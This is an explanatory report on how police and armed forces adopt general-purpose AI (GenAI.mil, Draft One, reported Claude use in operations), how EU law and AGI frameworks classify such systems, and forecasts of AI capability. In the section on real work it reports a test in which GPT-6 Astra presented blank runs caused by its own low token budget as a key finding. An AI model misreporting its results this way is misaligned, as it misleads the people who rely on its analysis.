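# Governing the use of general-purpose AI by police and armed forces

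## What are police and armed forces adopting, and who sets the rules?

Police forces and militaries have long used artificial intelligence, mostly in tools that each do one job. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* lists facial recognition, licence plate readers and crime-prediction models among the tools US police already had. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a single piece of software has been able to attempt almost any task a person can describe. The same model can help a student with a cover letter, draft an arrest report or summarise intelligence briefings. Police and soldiers are adopting such software quickly, and the rules for it are still patchy.

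### The terms

A general-purpose AI model can attempt a very wide range of tasks from instructions alone. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. US defence staff can use one of these, Google's Gemini, through an official chatbot portal. In policing, the model is usually built into another company's product, where users don't see it. The COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports local policing, describes the report-writing tool Draft One as based on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a rival tool from the firm Truleo as running on Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

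A product built on such a model is a general-purpose AI system. ChatGPT Mil, the US military's version of ChatGPT, is open-ended. Draft One does a single task, but it is still a general-purpose AI system because its underlying model could do far more. Distinguishing the model from the system is useful because the company that trains the model, the company that builds the product and the agency that uses it are often separate organisations, each with some say over how it is used.

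Narrow AI means a system trained and tested for one defined task, such as the licence plate readers police use or the software that the Pentagon's Project Maven began developing in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video.

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The trade news site DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that US defence staff now build their own agents. Police use of agents is still mostly a prospect. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that he expects departments to put all their data into a model and ask it for the most likely suspect, which would leave police and prosecutors to work backwards from the answer. The closest product on sale may be Axon Assistant, from the maker of Draft One. Axon (2026) says it helps officers research a case or create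 an alert for a wanted person.

The last term, decision-support system, means software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes, whatever technology it uses. BriefAI, from the police-software company Mark43, summarises a case for investigators and lists what remains to be done. Comparable military software proposes courses of action to a commander. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) cites research that used language models to generate and analyse such plans, as well as work that recommends the models only as aids to human operators.

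### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the portal through which the US Department of Defense gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, but an official change of name needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal opened on December 9, 2025 with a military version of Gemini. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on staff computers, and people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether it came from hackers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth settled the question, saying he expected everyone in the department to log in, learn the tool and use AI every day.

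The department's own figures show very fast growth since then. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, put the number of AI users in December at 80,000 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The portal had more than 1.2 million users by late April, and in May Michael cited 1.5 million (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). At the start of July, Kelley (2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) reported a figure of almost 1.7 million from Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley also counted more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, joined Gemini on August 31. In late September, Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, from a workforce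 of about 3 million.

These figures come from officials promoting the programme, and they measure different things. A cumulative count includes anyone who logged in only once because the memo told them to. The September figure is more informative because it covers a single week, but it doesn't show how much work anyone did with the tool. The agent counts are even less precise. Stanley gives "more than 100,000", while the Department of War's official AI website claims "hundreds of thousands" in the portal's first six months. It is also unclear how many of these would count as agents on the definition above. Some may be saved instructions for tasks such as filling out travel forms, rather than programs that act by themselves over many steps.

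Most of the work on the portal appears to be routine. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of it told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are cleared for sensitive but not classified material. The department has wider ambitions, however. Smith reports that Michael described three layers of AI use, in office work, intelligence and warfighting, with warfighting as the main focus. The number of portal users is therefore a poor measure of how widely AI is used in military operations.

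### Claude in Caracas and Iran

The best-known reports of operational use concern Claude, a model made by Anthropic that is not on GenAI.mil. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that US forces had used Claude in the January raid on Caracas that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They had access to it through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. The report did not specify what Claude did in the operation.

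After the United States began striking Iran at the end of February, the Journal reported that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios. That would make it a consequential decision-support system, as defined above. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. They are decent evidence that US commands had Claude in their working software during the two operations, but weak evidence of how much it contributed to any particular strike.

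### Draft One

In 2024 Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, launched Draft One, which drafts the narrative section of a police report, where the officer tells what happened. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When the officer stops recording, the body camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can open Draft One, select one or more recordings, and enter the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer also chooses a length, from about 200 to 800 words. The software then analyses the transcript and suggests details to add, which the officer can type or dictate. The model turns all of this into prose.

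The draft can contain only what somebody said aloud or the officer added, so Axon advises officers to narrate as they work and to repeat back what people tell them. It has a bracketed placeholder wherever the audio lacks something the narrative needs, and the officer cannot submit the report until every placeholder is gone. At the end, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to it. However, an officer using the web version can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the statement appears.

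Draft One's uses have also expanded. At launch, according to Police Magazine, it worked only from the camera's transcript, and its default settings limited it to minor incidents, excluding arrests and felonies. According to the 2026 guide, an officer can produce a draft without a recording, using only dictated or typed notes. The system does not store those notes, but the audit trail shows that the officer supplied some. The EFF, a US digital-rights group, reviewed public records from agencies using Draft One and found it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI had written.

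The firmest figure for police use of Draft One is an old one from its seller. In April 2025, Axon (2025) reported that it had been used for over 100,000 incident reports and had saved 2.2 million minutes, or about 22 minutes a report. The time savings draw on user surveys, and *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) disputes them. Axon's president, Josh Isner, has called Draft One the fastest-adopted product in the company's history, as reported in CUNY's *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025), but that doesn't show how many agencies use it. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* gives a figure of more than 500 agencies, but this refers to Axon Assistant, which translates conversations and answers policy questions through the body camera, not Draft One.

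### Other countries, and use without approval

Draft One has customers outside the United States. Axon has announced that the Grande Prairie Police Service in Alberta, Canada, is deploying it. In Australia, ABC News reported in October 2026 on a test of the tool against a past case. Johansson and Riihonen describe a NATO research group that set out to identify military uses of large language models by following civilian advances. This is research rather than deployment, and it shows European militaries starting from the same commercial models as everyone else.

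Official programmes also don't cover all use, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police, in England, told Members of Parliament that Microsoft's Copilot was the source of a false entry in a police intelligence report about football supporters, which described a match that had never taken place. He had earlier denied that AI was to blame. Adoption figures based on purchases and log-ins probably understate the total, since even a chief constable can be wrong about whether his own force used AI in a document under parliamentary scrutiny.

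### Where the rules come from

Four sources of rules apply to all this, and they do not line up neatly.

Legislation and treaties are the most authoritative rules, but so far they have the fewest provisions specific to general-purpose AI. The Spokesman-Review found that at least two US states, California and Utah, have laws on generative AI in police reports. Both require disclosure and add safeguards on accuracy. More than a dozen states regulate older or related technologies such as facial recognition and drones, but there is no consistent national framework. The European Union's general AI Act covers police but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, Congress can attach conditions to the armed forces' use of AI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Geneva Conventions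 and their protocols apply to any weapons a state uses, including those that use AI, and governments have spent more than a decade discussing a further agreement on autonomous weapons.

Where no statute applies, the agency's own policy sets most of the rules. It can be a written order like Hegseth's memo, which shows that policy can increase use as well as limit it. It can also be a software setting. Police administrators decide whether Draft One inserts deliberate errors to catch officers who don't read the draft, whether it requires a minimum amount of editing, and how the signed statement is worded. Two neighbouring forces could therefore use the same product under quite different rules. Policy is quick to write and can be very specific, but the agency it restrains can usually rewrite it.

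Supplier contracts are a newer and contested source of rules. A usage restriction is a supplier's limit on what its model may be used for, imposed by contract, by training the model to refuse, or by technical controls. Draft One's launch setting on minor incidents was a mild technical restriction, a default that agencies could go beyond. Anthropic wanted much firmer restrictions in its dealings with the Department of Defense, with contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on access for all "lawful purposes", and Vincent reports that the dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil.

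Courts act last, because they generally need somebody to bring a case first. They can check the government directly, as when a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the department had acted unlawfully in designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after that dispute. They also shape police practice through evidence, because a defence lawyer can question the officer who signed an AI-drafted report. But courts depend on someone knowing that AI played a part, and on lawyers who understand it. Cris Moore, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told The Spokesman-Review that the pace of adoption makes it hard for the legal community to keep up.

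### Why police and soldiers answer to different law

Police act on people whom their own state governs and whose rights it must respect. Constitutional law, criminal procedure, human rights law and, in Europe, data protection law all protect the person an officer is dealing with, who may be innocent and is entitled to challenge what the state does. An officer needs a legal ground to search or arrest someone, and may use lethal force only in narrow circumstances, broadly to protect life. A judge may later read much of what police write down.

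In armed conflict, international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict) lets a soldier attack an enemy combatant on the basis of that person's status, without any finding of guilt or immediate threat. It also requires the attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Courts review few of these judgements. If an AI system misidentifies someone, police may make an unlawful arrest that a lawyer can contest within days, whereas armed forces may strike a civilian and may be the only body able to investigate the strike.

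Which rules apply depends more on the activity than on whether police or soldiers carry it out. Soldiers who police a city at home are largely under domestic law, and human rights law does not automatically stop applying in wartime. Most people who use GenAI.mil are neither policing nor fighting. A logistics clerk who asks ChatGPT Mil to edit a supply contract must follow the ordinary rules on procurement, privacy and government records.

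## What separates a general-purpose system from a narrow tool?

Draft One does one job, using a model that could do many others. A police force could reasonably classify it as a tool with a known purpose, like a licence plate reader, or as an open-ended system, like ChatGPT. The choice affects which rules apply and what evidence the force should ask for before buying it.

### Six capabilities

The most obvious difference is breadth. Project Maven's early software could find objects in drone video, but it couldn't write a memo about them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) points out that the model that drafts an officer's email can also summarise a witness statement or triage a report that a child or vulnerable adult may be at risk (a safeguarding referral). Researchers measure breadth by testing one model on many kinds of task and counting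 how many it does to a set standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ten areas of human ability, ranging from general knowledge to speed. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree, with five levels, so any line between narrow and general is partly a choice.

Users direct general-purpose systems in plain language. To build a narrow tool, developers have to define the task, collect labelled examples and train a model on them. With a general-purpose model, Relins and Birks write, a new application requires only a prompt. An agency could learn more from timing how long an ordinary employee takes to get usable work on a new task than from existing tests of instruction-following. In the military, defence staff don't need a machine-learning team to build their own agents on GenAI.mil,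 so new uses can appear without any specialist having looked at them.

Transfer is the ability to do tasks that a model wasn't trained for. For example, an intelligence analyst might give a model captured maintenance logs and ask how many vehicles an enemy unit can still field. To measure transfer, testers need problems unlike anything in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues score models on on-the-spot reasoning, which covers deduction, planning and working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0 out of 10, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 7. These scores are hard to interpret because developers train models on so much text that it may include similar problems without the testers knowing.

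A general-purpose system may also combine several kinds of data. A detective could supply CCTV footage, a recorded interview and a phone's location history, and ask for a single timeline. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both visual and auditory processing, and GPT-5 4 out of 10 for visual and 6 out of 10 for auditory. Their framework also tests whether a model can hold and modify information across formats, which is closer to what the detective needs.

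Software tools let a model act as well as write. An AI agent used by police might run a number plate through several databases and then file a request for camera footage. Developers often measure tool use with tasks that a computer can check, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed such checks was frequently still unfit for use. These tests also leave out permissions, which matter a great deal in security work because the same model can do far more harm if it can change a police record than if it can only read one.

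Finally, some systems can work for long stretches unattended. Researchers usually measure this ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can finish, and that time has been rising quickly. A military agent might follow ship-tracking data and radio reports for a week and revise its assessment every morning. It would need to remember what it had learned, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new information over the long term. An agent can partly work around this by keeping written notes.

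No single one of these capabilities makes a system general-purpose. A licence plate reader works unattended for months and sends its results to other software, but nobody can ask it to do anything else. General-purpose systems differ from narrow tools mainly in the breadth of what they can do and in taking instructions in plain language. The other capabilities make the consequences of using them more serious.

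### The European Union's definitions

The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models and systems separately. Article 3(63), as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its maker markets it. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes".

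"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a rough test. A model will usually qualify if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model limited to transcribing speech does not qualify even above the threshold, while a model below it does if it is versatile enough. The threshold is convenient because a company can count the operations, but the amount of computing used in training is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

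Article 3(63) triggers duties for the company that supplies the model, not for the police force that uses it. The company must keep technical documentation, tell those who build products with the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its supplier must also evaluate it, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the model duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies over them since August 2026.

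Article 3(66) matters less directly, because the Act regulates systems mainly by their use. A system is "high-risk" if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, several of them in law enforcement. From December 2, 2027, high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, data quality and human oversight. A chatbot is hard to classify because it has no single use. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on how the supplier presents the product. If the manuals, contracts and advertising describe a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material suggests the opposite.

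### Definitions based on human ability

The best-known attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) compare systems with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates systems by performance and generality. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance rises from "Emerging" to "Competent", which means matching the median skilled adult, then to "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" beyond everyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso, and report that general systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI" on this scheme. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also object to having only two categories of generality. That objection seems right for security work, where a system that handles all of a force's paperwork but cannot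 interpret an image is neither narrow nor fully general.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten areas, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most modern IQ tests. Each area is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

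Under a simple average, a system could score 90 without being able to store any new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore recalculates the score with a range of averaging formulas that differ in how much one weak ability lowers the total. A geometric mean, for instance, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero. The equal weights are also a judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory of human abilities is independent of AI, but the choices of how to adapt the tests, weight them and set the pass mark are not. It argues that researchers should disclose those choices.

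If a law required special approval before police or armed forces could use anything in the "general" column of the DeepMind grid, it would cover ordinary chatbots, because even the "Emerging" level counts as general. If the law applied only from "Competent AGI" upwards, regulators would need an agreed set of tasks and reliable human scores for comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on the grid, finds that existing efforts still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or include robust comparisons with people. The grid still offers a way to phase in safeguards. Its creators modelled it on the levels used for self-driving cars, and like those levels it links each step to metrics, risks and changes in how people work with the system, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

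A law that used the 100-point definition would start to apply very late. GPT-5 fell 43 points short, but it could already draft a plausible police report. The score also includes abilities that matter little to police, such as keeping a musical beat, and leaves out the kind of specialist knowledge an investigator needs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't directly predict automation. It may be useful for tracking research, but it would be a poor way to decide when rules about arrests or air strikes should apply.

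### Does the packaging matter?

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, want governance documents to distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI. They say the distinction "must follow the model, not the wrapper", so a product built on a general-purpose model is general-purpose even if it is advertised for a modest task.

Relins and Birks start with how developers build narrow tools. They must define a correct answer before they can train the system, so they end up with an error rate, known weaknesses and a clear idea of what the tool contributes to a decision. A general-purpose model has none of these for the task at hand. It produces open-ended prose, it has absorbed biases from its training text, and it can fluently justify an answer it reached in some other way. Relins and Birks argue that the model carries these properties into every product. Police branding and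 a one-button interface don't remove them, though they may make a buyer less likely to ask about them.

They apply the same rule to chains of software. If a general-purpose model performs any step, such as extracting details from free text or writing a summary that a later stage acts on, they would treat the whole system as general-purpose for assurance. For example, a crime-mapping program that predicts burglaries from the date, place and method of past ones is a narrow tool when clerks enter the data, and the force can measure how often it is right. If a language model instead reads officers' reports and fills in the method, its misreadings feed into the predictions. The error rate measured on the clerks' data then no longer applies, even though the mapping program hasn't changed.

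The opposing view is that an agency should assess a tightly limited application by its use. The Commission's draft classifies high-risk systems this way, making the intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under a listed use. A rule based on the underlying model would cover many more systems, even a grammar checker. Some governments worry that the use-based approach could still cover too much. A Council of the EU paper (2026) records that in January Ireland, on behalf of a group of member states, raised concerns that overly broad requirements would make supportive police systems ineffective in practice.

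This reply works in the burglary example if the language model may return only one of ten methods of entry, or "unclear". The force can then have people label a thousand reports by hand, compare their labels with the model's answers and calculate an error rate, broken down by neighbourhood if it wishes. Used this way, the model is very like an ordinary classifier. The error rate may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model, but the same is true of a narrow tool after retraining.

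Draft One is harder to classify because its packaging limits the subject, but its output is still open-ended prose. A narrative can leave out the moment when a suspect put his hands up, or describe one man as "aggressive" and another as "distressed", without containing a sentence that anyone could mark as false. Doing only one job therefore isn't enough to make a product narrow, because narrowness depends on how tightly the packaging restricts the output.

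Packaging can also change while the model stays the same. For instance, Draft One's uses have widened since its launch. European law partly addresses this, since an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the duties of its provider. DLA Piper (2026) extends this point to those who put a multi-purpose chatbot to a high-risk use. But the stakes can rise without anyone deciding to change the purpose. Relins and Birks give the example of a routine incident summary that a supervisor later reads when deciding whether to escalate a safeguarding concern.

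The two approaches partly overlap. Relins and Birks accept that evidence from a specific policing use could eventually justify deployment for that use. The Commission treats linked components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. The approaches differ mainly in their starting assumption. Under the EU Act, the provider assesses its own system, subject to supervision, and a narrow purpose counts in the system's favour. Relins and Birks would assume that the model's problems are present until someone shows otherwise. Their assumption seems the better default for police, provided a supplier can rebut it with measured results on a tightly restricted output. Otherwise, the general-purpose category would soon include most office software and be of little use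 to buyers.

### Four tools compared

The table applies the definitions to four tools that a police force might buy. The column on high risk follows the Commission's draft.

| Tool | Relins and Birks | General-purpose under the AI Act? | High-risk under the AI Act? | *Levels of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matcher | Narrow | No | Yes, if it identifies people remotely | Narrow, however accurate |
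| Report-drafting tool | General-purpose | The model is; the product may not be | Probably not | General model, narrow task |
| Chatbot that searches case files | General-purpose | Yes, model and system | Depends on the uses its supplier allows for | General |
| Agent that plans a surveillance operation | General-purpose | Yes, model and system | Yes, if it profiles a person | General |

A narrow tool can still be high-risk. A face matcher that compares a CCTV image with custody photographs is narrow on every definition, but it faces some of the strictest European rules. The Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk and bans police from using it in real time in public places, with limited exceptions. If the supplier adds a language model that writes a paragraph explaining each match, the whole product would count as general-purpose under the rule on chains. That classification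 is too broad for the match score, which the paragraph cannot change, but it is reasonable for the page the officer reads, because a persuasive explanation could make a weak match look strong.

The clearest disagreement is over the report-drafting tool. Relins and Birks classify it as general-purpose because of the model inside it. Article 3(66) also requires the system itself to be able to serve a variety of purposes, and a product locked to police narratives arguably can't. The tool isn't clearly high-risk either. The examples on the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page place administrative tasks and the transcription of interviews outside the high-risk class, and do not mention report drafting. If the tool started to rate the credibility of witnesses, it would move onto the high-risk list. As long as it only drafts reports, a force could buy it in Europe with few AI-specific duties,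 whereas Relins and Birks would hold it to their most demanding standard of evidence.

The chatbot's classification can depend on a single question. The European Commission does not count searching case material as evaluating evidence, even when the software searches by meaning across text, audio and video. An officer who asks for every statement that mentions a red van is only searching. If the officer then asks whether one of those witnesses is reliable, the chatbot is evaluating evidence, which is a high-risk use. Asking which of five men is the most likely culprit, as Ferguson expects departments to do, would involve profiling, and the draft allows no exemption for that. An officer can type all three questions into the same chatbot, so a supplier that wants to stay outside the high-risk class would have to exclude the second and third uses consistently in everything it publishes, and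 preferably build the product to refuse them.

The surveillance agent reads a case file, predicts where a suspect will go, chooses observation points and assigns officers. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says the Act's rules for systems and models cover them. Under the draft guidelines, the agent's linked steps would be assessed together. Predicting a named person's movements from personal data is profiling, so the agent would be high-risk when used by police. An agent that only scheduled shifts and vehicles would count as administrative. If an intelligence service used the surveillance agent exclusively for national security, the Act wouldn't apply, although Relins and Birks's reasons for caution would be just as strong.

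*Levels of AGI* and the 100-point score would classify the police agent and the intelligence agent the same way, because both assess what the model can do. Neither result would change if the agency let the agent switch on cameras itself instead of proposing where to put them.

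## How soon could AI do most of the work of an officer or analyst?

Debates about when AI will take over police or intelligence work often confuse three dates that can be years apart: when a model can do a task in a test, when it does the task reliably at work, and when a police force or military deploys it. GPT-4 could turn a transcript into a plausible police narrative in 2023. Axon launched Draft One, its tool for drafting police reports, in 2024, and in 2026 Fradella and White were still disputing whether it saved officers any time.

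If current trends hold, AI models could do most of an intelligence analyst's desk tasks in tests by about 2028. They will probably take longer to become reliable enough to need little checking, and getting them onto classified networks may take longer still. AI is much further from doing a patrol officer's whole job, because so much of that job is physical.

### Task length in tests

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. It rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, nearly all of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a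 curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the task length, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. These figures imply that k is about 1, which gives the model a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model's 95% horizon would be about 50 minutes and its 99% horizon about 10 minutes.

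The last two numbers are only an illustration, since METR does not report a 99% horizon and would need many more very short tasks to measure one, but they show why the choice of threshold matters. The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the main problem with these models is reliability. The 10-minute figure is more relevant than the 16-hour one for an officer who must swear to a report in court.

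A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take a person. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The human comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what an analyst who has followed the same militia for ten years does in two days.

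The trend has attracted more attention than any single score. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If the horizon was 16 hours on May 8, 2026, it would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, after 3.3 more doublings.

| Doubling time | Days needed | 50% horizon reaches 160 hours |
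|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 651 | February 2028 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 435 | July 2027 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 296 | End of February 2027 |

At 80% reliability the starting point is 4 hours, so the same target takes 5.3 doublings. On the middle trend, that gives April 2028.

The measurements behind this projection are poor for the longest tasks. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because the best models now solve most of its tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its recent estimates by up to 20%. Even if the true starting point were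 half as long, though, the projected date would slip by only one doubling, or three to six months. Whether the test tasks resemble real work matters much more.

### Performance on real work

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks its own staff do, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers graded the results against the standard they would apply to an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

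In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. This would worry an intelligence agency, because an analyst who made the same kind of error might mistake a broken sensor for an enemy withdrawal.

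Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. This is a small study of one employer, but its research, data analysis and short written reports resemble the work of many intelligence analysts more closely than METR's software tasks do.

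The gap may also be closing quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Results for freelance work have also risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, which took people 29 hours on average. The best model completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The projects don't include talking to clients, physical work or jobs lasting months.

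OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of agents used by the company's own researchers rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring a model's training but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

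These figures can support both optimists and sceptics, because agents may be getting much better at sometimes finishing long tasks while improving slowly at finishing short ones dependably. Police and intelligence work mostly needs dependability. If three and six hours are typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, METR's type of curve gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 55 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 17. This is a crude calculation from two points, but Naam reaches a similar figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google.

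### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of AGI vary partly because forecasters mean different things by it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman's claim is hard to reconcile with that definition, because a month later OpenAI's own agents failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can carry out long computer tasks independently.

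Some forecasters focus on when AI will speed up its own development. The main evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, less than a year away (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

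Forecasts about particular jobs are more useful for this question. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job as a researcher. The AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Surveys have tended to give later dates. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the 50% date was 2116. The survey is now three years old, so the gap between the two answers is more informative than either date. A police chief who hears that "experts expect AGI by 2047" should ask which question the experts were answering.

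Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

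The time-horizon forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* was also too low. When the record was about five hours, the paper's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Two and a half months after the release of the model that held that record, Anthropic released one whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours.

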